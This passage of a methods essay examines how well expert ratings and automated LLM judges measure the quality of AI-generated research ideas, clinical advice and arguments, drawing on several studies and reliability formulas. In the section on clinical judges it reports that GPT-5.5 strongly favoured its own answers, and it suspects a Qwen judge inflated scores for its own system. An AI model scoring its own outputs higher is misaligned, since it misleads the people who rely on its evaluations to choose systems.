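| *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* | Marking errors in single translations | Choosing costs about a third less |
| Zhao and colleagues, 50 paintings per category | About 7 expert-hours | About 108 expert-hours |

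The lawyers had three responses per task, which required either three scores or three pairwise choices, so the difference in total time depended only on the time per judgement. The painting specialists took about as long to compare a pair as to rate a single painting, but each had 612 pairs to compare and only 50 paintings to rate.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of comparison is intrinsic to the format, and they support this with two controls. They converted the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, so that both formats had the same number of verdicts, and they recalculated the rankings with the same number of specialists in each format. Neither control equalised the time spent, which averaged about 28 minutes per specialist for rating and more than seven hours for comparing.

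Giving both methods equal time would change the result considerably. In the 28 minutes a specialist spent rating, they could make only about 40 comparisons, and linking 50 paintings in one ranking takes at least 49. Adding more raters would also narrow the gap in reliability. The average correlation between two specialists' rankings was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, nine specialists who rate would give about as reliable an order as five who compare. With nine in each of the three categories, the ratings would take about 13 hours, compared with 108 for the comparisons. This is only an estimate, since the formula assumes independent errors, but it suggests that rating would take far less time for the same reliability.

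Researchers don't have to compare every pair. Zhao and colleagues compared 612 pairs per category, half of the possible total. In a test where an AI model made the choices, that half gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a correlation of 0.986. Later studies could probably use fewer pairs, although closely matched suggestions are hard to rank without direct comparisons.

### When scores are needed

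To decide whether an answer is safe enough to send to a patient, a clinic needs a threshold, which comparisons alone can't supply. The clinic could compare each answer with one known to be barely acceptable, but someone would first have to make a point-wise judgement that the reference answer was barely acceptable.

Scores are also easier to extend to new systems. If a new system appears next year, the same raters can score its answers on the old scale without rereading every earlier answer. With pairwise comparisons, raters would have to compare the new answers with some of the old ones to place them on the same scale. Scores from different years are comparable only if the raters still interpret the anchors the same way. Researchers can check this by mixing in a few of last year's suggestions without telling the raters.

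These advantages matter much less when the choice is between two systems that are both known to be safe. Comparison is then the more natural format, particularly for short suggestions whose quality is hard to define in a rubric.

### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to add a "both bad" option to each comparison. Raters in Chen and colleagues' study had this option and chose it in an average of 0.4% of the overall-quality comparisons involving the six highest-ranked systems and 4.5% of those involving the six lowest. The main analysis counted these votes as draws, which discards their information about absolute quality.

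In a second analysis, Chen and colleagues treated each vote rejecting both proposals as two wins for an imaginary acceptable proposal, one over each. The ranking hardly changed. This method still can't show which systems are acceptable, because the imaginary proposal never loses, so the Bradley-Terry model can't place it at a definite point on the scale. Asking raters to also mark each proposal as acceptable or not would solve this with little extra effort.

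Raters can also sort suggestions into groups before ranking them. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, asked five counselling professionals and four AI systems to judge subject lines that language models had written for 23 counselling emails. Each email had eleven subject lines, too many for people to rank comfortably at once, so the judges sorted them into good, fair and poor, then ranked them within each group.

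The ranking added little to the labels. A model's average rank correlated at −0.97 with its share of "good" labels, which is partly inevitable because every subject line in the good group ranked above the rest. The ranking did separate GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both had 73% good labels but had average ranks of 3.21 and 3.46, respectively. The reported alpha of 0.70 for the labels is a poor measure of how well the judges agreed, because the researchers had first removed 116 of the 253 subject lines for low agreement.

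A more ambitious design takes the order from comparisons and the level from ratings. Zhao and colleagues looked for paintings that the specialists had given nearly the same rating, and picked up to two each at scores of 2, 3 and 4. These paintings served as anchors. The researchers then calculated every painting's position $q$ from the comparisons, while pulling the anchors towards their ratings, and converted the positions to scores from 1 to 5:

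$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq + b)}}$$

The anchors determine $a$ and $b$. Suppose one anchor is at position −1 with a rating of 2, and another is at position 1 with a rating of 4. Then $a$ is about 1.1 and $b$ is 0. A suggestion at position 0 gets a score of 3, and one at position 2 gets 4.6, although nobody has rated either.

Zhao and colleagues calculated the scores with two ranking methods, and the results differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without. This shows that the scores don't depend much on the ranking method, but they could still be wrong, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors.

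For AI advice, a larger group of clinicians could compare answers while a few specialists thoroughly check perhaps ten of them and score those against concrete anchors. The ten should cover the whole range of quality, including some answers close to the cut-off for release. The specialists would then spend their limited time on the scores that set the level of the whole scale. Those scores would need particular care, because if the specialists were all one point too generous, nearly every answer would look better than it should.

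## Does a high rating mean a good suggestion?

Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose that in 1980 three physicians scored two pieces of advice for ordinary back pain. All three would probably have agreed perfectly, giving a 5 to a week of bed rest and a 2 to carrying on as normally as possible. Later trials found that patients who stayed active did at least as well as those who rested, and often slightly better. The physicians would have rated the worse advice higher, and a hundred colleagues with the same training would probably have made the same mistake.

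Many studies infer from higher expert ratings that an AI's suggestions are better than people's. This assumes that expert ratings track quality, which is hard to test because someone has to use the suggestions and measure what happens. Even if raters judge each source's average quality correctly, they might not be able to tell which of its suggestions are good.

### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

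Two linked studies tested whether a high rating means a good suggestion, using research ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Then 79 researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing their source, spending about half an hour on each review.

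AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84. The difference was significant whether the researchers counted reviews, ideas or reviewers as the sample. The averages for expected effectiveness, 5.47 for AI ideas and 5.13 for human ideas, did not differ significantly.

When Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom 56.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether anyone could carry out the idea.

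In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 other researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, worked on it for about 100 hours, and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

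| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before the work, AI ideas led by 1.17 points on predicted effectiveness, but afterwards they trailed by 0.66. On the final scale, the typical AI idea scored between 3, which meant that a method was mostly no better than existing ones, and 5, which meant mixed results.

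The steady average for human ideas makes the first reviewers look more accurate than they were. They were nearly right about the average but could not tell which human ideas would work, since the correlation between predicted and final effectiveness was only 0.02. For AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement, so AI proposals rated as more exciting tended to receive lower excitement ratings as papers.

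These correlations are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a correlation of 0.17 has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noise in the scores also pulls correlations towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{before}}\,R_{\text{after}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{before}}$ and $R_{\text{after}}$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of average scores. If they were 0.4 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would be observed as about 0.24. The first reviewers may therefore have had more insight than the observed correlation implies. But anyone who picks ideas by their ratings has to use the noisy ratings, so a fair estimate of how useful the ratings are for picking ideas corrects only for noise in the final scores.

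#### 181 reviews or 43 ideas

In Si and colleagues' final scores, human ideas rated significantly higher than AI ideas for effectiveness when each of the 181 reviews counted as a separate observation (p = 0.01). The difference was not significant (p = 0.27) when they first averaged the four or five reviews of each project, which left 43 observations.

The results differ because reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas. If a method fails on every benchmark, all four of its reviewers will mark it down, but only one idea has failed. The published figures imply a standard error of the difference of about 0.30 with reviews as the unit and 0.50 with ideas as the unit. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between reviews of the same project, by the formula given earlier for raters with correlated errors. At that correlation, the average of 4.2 reviews per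 project gave as much information as about 1.5 independent reviews, and all 181 reviews gave as much as about 65.

A smaller part of the gap between the p-values arises because the test on reviews was one-sided and the test on ideas was two-sided. A one-sided test on the 43 ideas, without the correction for testing several criteria, would still give a p-value of about 0.10.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. The 181 reviews are good evidence that similar reviewers would score this set of human projects higher than this set of AI projects. For a claim about AI ideas in general, the ideas are the sample, and there were only 43 of them. Ten more reviews of every project would make the first p-value even smaller without adding any ideas to that sample.

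The AI ideas' larger fall in score was significant even with 43 ideas (p = 0.003 for effectiveness), probably because this effect was larger than the final gap between AI and human ideas. AI ideas fell by 1.83 points more than human ideas, which is their initial lead of 1.17 plus their final deficit of 0.66. Si and colleagues instead explain that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. But this only works if the two scores are well correlated, and here they barely were. The result is strong evidence that the AI ideas' lead shrank, but it doesn't show that the human ideas ended up better.

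#### Objections

Some of that initial lead may have been luck. AI ideas led by only about 0.4 points on expected effectiveness across all the ideas in the 2024 study, but by 1.17 among the 43 that researchers carried out. Ideas with unusually high scores have often had generous reviewers, so a new panel would probably have scored them lower even if nobody had run an experiment.

If the starting scores had been the averages of the full 2024 study, AI ideas would have fallen by about 1.4 points instead of 1.9, and human ideas by 0.3 instead of 0.1. AI ideas would then have fallen about 1.0 point more than human ideas, instead of 1.8. This correction is probably too large, because it assumes that the 43 ideas were no different from the rest. Asking new reviewers to score the original proposals again would have shown how much of the fall was luck.

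The outcome was also an expert rating. This matters less for effectiveness, because the second reviewers could see the results and rated the method against existing ones. It matters more for novelty, where the AI ideas lost a full point even though trying an idea doesn't make it less original. Reviewers may have found it easier to recognise earlier work in a finished paper, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else.

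The results may also depend on who carried out the ideas. Only one person worked on each, and a more skilled researcher might have made some of the failed ideas work. But there is little sign that differences between the researchers favoured either group of ideas. The people working on AI ideas spent fewer hours (94 on average, against 113) but knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

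Finally, the AI ideas came from a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken, and the human writers did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked them in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The comparison therefore can't show whether people or current AI systems have better research ideas. The finding about ratings is more likely to carry over, because it concerns how well experienced reviewers can predict results from a written proposal. The same doubt about predicting results applies to the rankings in *Ideation Arena*, where experts also chose between ideas that nobody had tried.

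#### What the first reviewers missed

Many reviewers on the first panel assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", while admitting that the method might not work at all. The second panel nearly always discussed the actual results. It also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which the first panel had rarely mentioned.

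Some AI proposals were attractive partly because of plans that were impractical to carry out. One included a plan for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used an automated judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the main findings.

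Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, which a reviewer could have discovered by searching for the dataset. More time per review would help reviewers catch such errors, but they still could not look up whether an untested method would work.

### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used measured results as the outcome, so they didn't need a second panel. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had tested on the same benchmarks, wrote descriptions without the results, and asked which method had performed better on more of the benchmarks. Twenty-five NLP researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

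The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what guessing would achieve. The 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 63%, so the panels may have had a little skill. The best researchers, one per topic, averaged 60.0%, but this isn't evidence of skill because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people each guessed at nine pairs, the top scorer would get nearly 70% right on average.

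Individual researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to agreement among conference reviewers. But each person's vote helps form the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. The researchers therefore agreed only a little more than they would have by chance, and the opinions they shared didn't help them pick the winner.

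A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585. The descriptions therefore contained useful clues, and the researchers' poor results can't all be due to unpredictable outcomes. The researchers often went wrong when the more mathematically complex method was the worse one. With more time, or with feedback on earlier predictions, people might also do better.

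### Judging whether a plan is sound

Some qualities depend less on results. An experiment with no fair comparison, for example, is badly designed before anyone runs it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 AI models judge a design from the plan alone. The researchers used an AI model to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results, from papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference. They labelled each plan as high or low in soundness based on the conference reviewers' scores for the full paper, and dropped papers with middling scores.

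Twelve machine-learning researchers then judged 327 of these plans, with one researcher for each plan. Their verdicts served as a second set of reference answers for the AI models, and the study did not set out to measure how well experts judge. Comparing the verdicts with the conference labels still shows how far the two match. The paper doesn't print the table below, but the accuracy figures it gives for AI models imply these counts:

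| Conference reviewers, who saw the full paper | Expert called the plan sound | Expert called the plan unsound |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness | 69 | 50 |
| Low soundness | 17 | 191 |

The two sources agreed on 260 plans, or 80%, which gives a kappa of 0.53. Of the plans the experts approved, 80% had a high label, compared with 21% of those they rejected and about 36% of all the plans.

The experts were much stricter than the conference reviewers, rejecting 42% of the plans with a high label. Some of those plans may have had flaws that the conference reviewers overlooked because they had seen good results. Others may have looked unsound because the extraction left out details from the paper. Only one expert rated each plan, so there is no way to tell how many of the rejections other experts would have agreed with.

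This is the clearest case here of early ratings predicting something later, but the later measure was another set of ratings, not the success of a project. Leaving out the middling papers also made the task easier. Still, experts plausibly judge soundness better than effectiveness, because they can see from the plan that a comparison is missing but not how the experiment will turn out.

### Medical advice

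#### The Nairobi clinics

Medicine offers outcomes that don't depend on reviewers' tastes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave it to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

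The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. When staff phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible. The published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of patients in that group failed to improve. Most of the errors must have been harmless in the short run, or harmful in ways that a phone call eight days later would not detect. For instance, an unnecessary antibiotic rarely stops a patient from feeling better.

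A 13% drop, the same as for treatment errors, would have taken the share of patients who failed to improve from 4.3% to 3.7%, close to the observed 3.8%. But the study was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance, and only 39% of patients answered the call, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the raters' judgments.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool. The trial assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Experts then reviewed 2,000 records. The odds of a more favourable rating were higher in the AI group, by a factor of 1.74 for the diagnosis and 1.71 for the treatment plan.

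Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the estimate favoured the AI group but was not statistically significant. It was compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, even though the ratings clearly improved. A small benefit is still possible, as is a later one, for example from better blood pressure control.

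One possible explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record more, and a reviewer who sees only the record may mistake a fuller note for a better consultation. The trial's prescribing data are consistent with this. Among patients with a fever, clinicians in the AI group made the correct antibiotic decision for 42%, compared with 46% in the other group. That comparison covers only 315 patients, so it can't rule out a modest improvement.

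#### Reading the record or seeing the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared raters who had only the written record with raters who had examined the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then saw and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without being told which was which. For 59 patients, physicians from a university and its teaching hospital also rated both versions from the written record alone.

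| Ratings of the same 59 patients' plans | Academic physicians, from records | On-site physicians, who had seen the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of plans with an error after AI feedback | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plan with AI feedback judged less harmful | about 38% | about 34% |
| Plan without AI feedback judged less harmful | about 13% | about 41% |

The academics clearly preferred the plans revised after AI feedback, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference. Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 patients because the on-site physicians had seen serious harm in the first plan or a large change between the two plans, so the percentages don't describe ordinary patients. In the main sample of 450, on-site physicians found an error in about 64% of plans before the feedback and 63% after it.

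It isn't obvious which group was right. Much of the difference came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up with more demanding treatment. Patient outcomes can't settle this, because for ethical reasons nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans.

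Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't rely on either group's opinion. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia. They missed about as many cases of all three conditions as before. The AI's advice brought no overall gain on these conditions, though the academics' preference may still have been correct for high blood pressure, which the tests did not cover.

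### What raters can know before anyone uses a suggestion

Before anyone uses a suggestion, a rater can judge it from its text, some background and their own knowledge. That is often enough to tell whether the suggestion is clear, contradicts known facts, follows accepted practice or leaves out an obvious step. A careful rating of these qualities doesn't need an outcome study to support it. For example, an expert can read a clinic's leaflet to check whether it tells parents when to seek emergency care.

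Fit with accepted practice is a less dependable guide, because accepted practice can be wrong. The imaginary physicians of 1980 would have marked down the better advice for back pain because it broke with convention. Rating for fit helps catch an AI system's careless departures from a guideline, but a suggestion that improves on the guideline will also score low.

Raters also can't see what users will do with a suggestion. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. If the panel was right, much of the advice was good but did little for patients because clinicians didn't fully follow it.

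In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. In 95% of encounters, they nevertheless reported that the AI had helped them provide better care. An expert who rates a list of recommendations as good on average assumes that the user will pick out the good ones, which these health workers mostly failed to do.

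Cases where expert ratings of AI suggestions clearly predicted a measured outcome are hard to find, partly because testing the suggestions takes so much work. A study would need about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between ratings and results. At 103 hours per idea, the average in the follow-up by Si and colleagues, that would take nearly 8,800 hours.

Using existing results takes much less effort, but the raters must not have seen them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a large collection of paired research ideas, with winners taken from public leaderboards. Researchers could mix a few dozen of these ideas into an ordinary rating study and report how often the panel preferred the winning idea.

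For new suggestions, a study can test a random sample instead of only the highest-rated ones. If a laboratory tests only its ten highest-rated ideas and six succeed, it doesn't know whether ten of the lowest-rated ideas would have done just as well.

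## Using a few experts as the standard for automated judges

Expert ratings take too long to collect for every AI-generated suggestion, so researchers often check an automated judge against a few experts and then let it score the rest. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used one language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to score the research proposals that each system in the study wrote for 277 test papers. Each proposal got three scores for novelty and six for qualities such as clarity and soundness. A human reviewer who spent half an hour on each proposal, as Si and colleagues' reviewers did, would need about 139 hours per system.

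Researchers usually check a judge by averaging the experts' scores on a sample and calculating how well the judge's scores correlate with those averages. Random errors in the experts' scores lower this correlation and make a good judge look worse than it is. If the experts share an error and the judge makes it too, the judge will look better than it is.

An automated judge chosen to match a few experts can repeat their errors on every suggestion it scores. Suppose three experts rate long answers 0.3 points too high, and the researchers choose the judge that matches them best. If system X writes long answers and system Y writes short ones, the judge will give X a false lead of about 0.3 points, and scoring more answers won't remove it.

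### How high the correlation can go

Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would not correlate perfectly with a panel, because the panel's mean contains error. Suppose the judge reports a suggestion's quality $Q$ exactly, and the panel's mean is $M = Q + e$, where $e$ is independent error. Then

$$\text{corr}(Q, M) = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{R_{\text{panel}}}$$

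The highest correlation a perfect judge can reach is therefore the square root of the reliability of the panel's mean. This is a special case of Charles Spearman's 1904 attenuation formula, because only the panel's scores contain random error. The formula appeared earlier in the discussion of research ideas rated before and after anyone tried them.

As before, $Q$ is the average quality rating that raters of this kind would give, so "perfect" means without the panel's random error but still with any mistakes its raters share.

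Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, checked their automated judges against 98 of the research proposals from Si and colleagues' 2024 study. Nearly all the proposals had only two or three reviews. Yu and colleagues repeatedly split each proposal's reviews at random into two halves and correlated the halves. They then used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of all the reviews together:

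| | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two halves | 0.262 | 0.123 |
| Estimated reliability of the reviewers' mean | 0.415 | 0.219 |
| Highest correlation for a perfect judge | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Correlation the automated judges reached | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.33 to 0.38 |

Yu and colleagues compare their novelty judges with 0.415, the correlation expected between the first panel and a second panel of the same kind. A judge at 0.39 therefore predicts the reviewers' mean about as well as another small panel would. They don't use 0.64, the best possible correlation, which is also useful because it shows how much the judge could improve. For feasibility, the judges exceed the 0.219 expected of a second panel, a figure that could easily be misreported as the best possible correlation, but they are still below the actual maximum of 0.47.

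All these figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the reliability of the novelty scores runs from 0.113 to 0.605, so the highest possible correlation could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.78. For feasibility, the interval includes zero. The researchers also used these 98 proposals to choose settings for one of the novelty judges, so its 0.39 may be too high. Raising the highest possible correlation for novelty to 0.9 would take a dozen or more reviews of each proposal.

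### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with each other

Studies sometimes defend an automated judge by showing that it agrees with the experts more closely than the experts agree with one another. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 managers to score ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on adherence to constraints, agreement with the recommendation, quality of justification, and actionability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same decisions.

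The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' averages, while pairs of managers correlated at only 0.158 on average. The paper concludes that the judge matches the panel's opinion "more consistently than any single expert aligns with another". That is true only on average, since at least one pair of managers reached 0.88. The bigger problem is that the judge was compared with the average of 16 people, while the managers were compared with one another individually.

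Averaging removes much of the individual error. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of the 16 managers' mean is roughly

$$\frac{16 \times 0.158}{1 + 15 \times 0.158} = 0.75$$

A perfect judge could therefore reach about 0.87. A seventeenth manager, no better than the others, should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the 16, which is more than twice the supposed human benchmark of 0.158. The judge's 0.715 is well above 0.34, so it probably did predict the average better than a typical manager would. But any judge that tracks the average will beat single raters on this measure, even if the average is wrong.

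The managers also gave nearly everything high marks, averaging 4.58 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for the judge. This bunching near the top of the scale may partly explain why their scores correlated so poorly with one another.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also report that the judge came within one point of the managers' average in 57.5% of cases, which they call acceptable. A judge that gave every decision a 5 would have done so in at least 60% of cases. If more than 40% of the managers' averages had been below 4, their overall average could not have been as high as 4.58.

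The judge's ranking of decisions is more useful than its absolute scores. Ozturk Birim and colleagues later used the judge to compare decisions written from vague and clarified instructions. A judge that scores both groups a point too low can still make that comparison, but it would be a poor way to decide which decisions deserve at least a 4. The evidence for the ranking is also weak, because each criterion was tested on only ten decisions. For actionability, the correlation was 0.53, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.87.

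### The benchmark of conceptual arguments

Cooper and colleagues' rated critiques of philosophical and other conceptual arguments are now used as a benchmark for automated judges. The benchmark, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a model's score as 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings.

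Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate from the agreement between their raters that the best possible judge would score about 85. By the attenuation formula, that corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72 for the expert ratings. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below 85, and they loosely expected scores to start approaching it in about a year.

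LMCA counts for 60% of their index, and a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a test of decision theory count for 20% each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Its LMCA score must have been at least 56, because the other two tests can contribute no more than 40 points. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models have probably done better.

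A model could score above 85 without being a better judge of arguments. The estimate assumes that a judge can predict only what the experts have in common, but a model could also learn Emery Cooper's personal views. She rated all but 16 of the critiques and was the only rater for most of them.

A high correlation also doesn't show that a judge's ratings are at the right level, because adding 0.2 to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged. Squared error does count such errors, but a judge can do well on it by giving every critique the dataset's average score. When Cooper and colleagues tested models in 2025, only a few of the leading ones had a lower squared error than that strategy would have produced.

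A judge's score also depends on the mix of critiques. Because style is correlated with quality in this dataset, Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by recognising style. Suppose half the critiques have a recognisable style and average 0.1, the other half average 0.7, and scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.2. A judge that recognised only the style would score 83, even though it couldn't tell good critiques from bad ones within either half.

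*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to train a model to rate like these experts. Before training, Qwen 3.6-27B gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of equally weak human-written ones. After training, it gave no critique in either group such a high score. Training also closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 in ranking critiques the model had not seen. The improvement persisted on reworded critiques, so the model had not simply memorised the original phrasing.

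This is good evidence that a model can learn to imitate an expert from a few hundred ratings. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to judge arguments, because it was trained and tested on the same expert's ratings. The researchers could check this on critiques that several people had rated. If training brought the model closer to Caspar Oesterheld's ratings as well as Emery Cooper's, it probably learned something the two have in common, but if it came closer only to Cooper's, it mostly learned her tastes.

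### When judges rank systems differently from specialists

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) compared automated judges with a much larger group of experts. The study used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool. 149 US physicians, matched to questions in their specialties, compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which system had written them. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. A judge that gives scores can go wrong in the same ways as one that compares pairs.

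Feng and colleagues ranked the four systems on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. They compared each judge's rankings with the physicians' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so the five criteria give 30 pairs in total. If there were no ties, the published averages imply these counts:

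| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs of systems in the same order as the physicians' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians ranked them last on all five criteria. Combining the three models matched the physicians less well than using Gemini or Claude alone, so adding judges does not reliably correct one judge's bias.

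The automated judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so a hospital that only wanted to find the best system would probably have made the same choice whether it relied on the judges or the physicians. But relying on the judges could have badly misled a hospital choosing between the general-purpose models.

Some of the mismatches matter less than others. For accuracy, physicians preferred Claude and Gemini almost equally (wins minus losses were −1.5% and −2.1% of comparisons), so a judge that reversed their order made no clear mistake. GPT-5.5 was far behind both at −21.1%.

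Self-preference may also affect Liu and colleagues' results, because the Qwen model that scored the proposals also powered their own system. That system scored up to 5.9% higher than rivals built on Claude and GPT models, and some of the lead could come from the judge scoring its own kind of writing higher. Liu and colleagues checked their measures with other judges and manual annotation. Yu and colleagues took the simpler precaution of leaving GPT-5.4 off their panel of judges because it had written some of the ideas.

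### What agreement with a small panel supports

Close agreement with a few experts is evidence that a judge can imitate those experts on that kind of content. Using the judge for anything else requires further argument. Yu and colleagues checked their judges on proposals about language models, then used them on ideas in 40 fields, including quantum optics and geriatrics. They acknowledge that the check does not establish agreement with experts in those fields. In addition, the original reviewers read full proposals, while the automated judges read summaries of roughly 100 or 250 words.

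The judge can also change the content it scores. Liu and colleagues trained their system partly on scores from an automated judge. Such training rewards a system for producing whatever the judge scores highly, including features that were rare in the sample the experts checked. A judge that matched the experts before the training may therefore match them less well on what the system writes afterwards.

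One person's opinions can spread from study to study in this way. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), another team used 747 of the LMCA critiques to test whether training had changed a model's judgement, by measuring how far the model's judgements were from those of one reference rater. If that rater has an unusual view of an argument, a model that adopts the view will appear to have improved.

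Researchers who want to know what average score the experts would have given can correct the judge with a small random sample. The experts score, say, 50 new answers from each system, and the researchers add the average gap between expert and judge to the judge's average for all the answers:

$$\text{corrected average} = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{H}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{J}_{\text{sample}})$$

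Here $\bar{J}$ is the judge's average and $\bar{H}$ is the experts' average. In the managerial study, the gap between them was 1.05 points. Each system needs a separate correction, because a single correction for all of them would leave a judge's preference for its own answers in place. On average, the separate corrections remove the judge's departures from the panel, but they keep the panel's mistakes.

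### When the judge may be right

When an automated judge disagrees with the panel, the judge may be right. At a reliability of 0.415, the figure for the novelty scores, a perfect judge would put about 28% of pairs of proposals in the opposite order from the reviewers' mean, assuming that quality and rating errors are normally distributed. The reviewers would be wrong about all of those pairs, but a study that used their scores as the standard would count each one as the judge's error.

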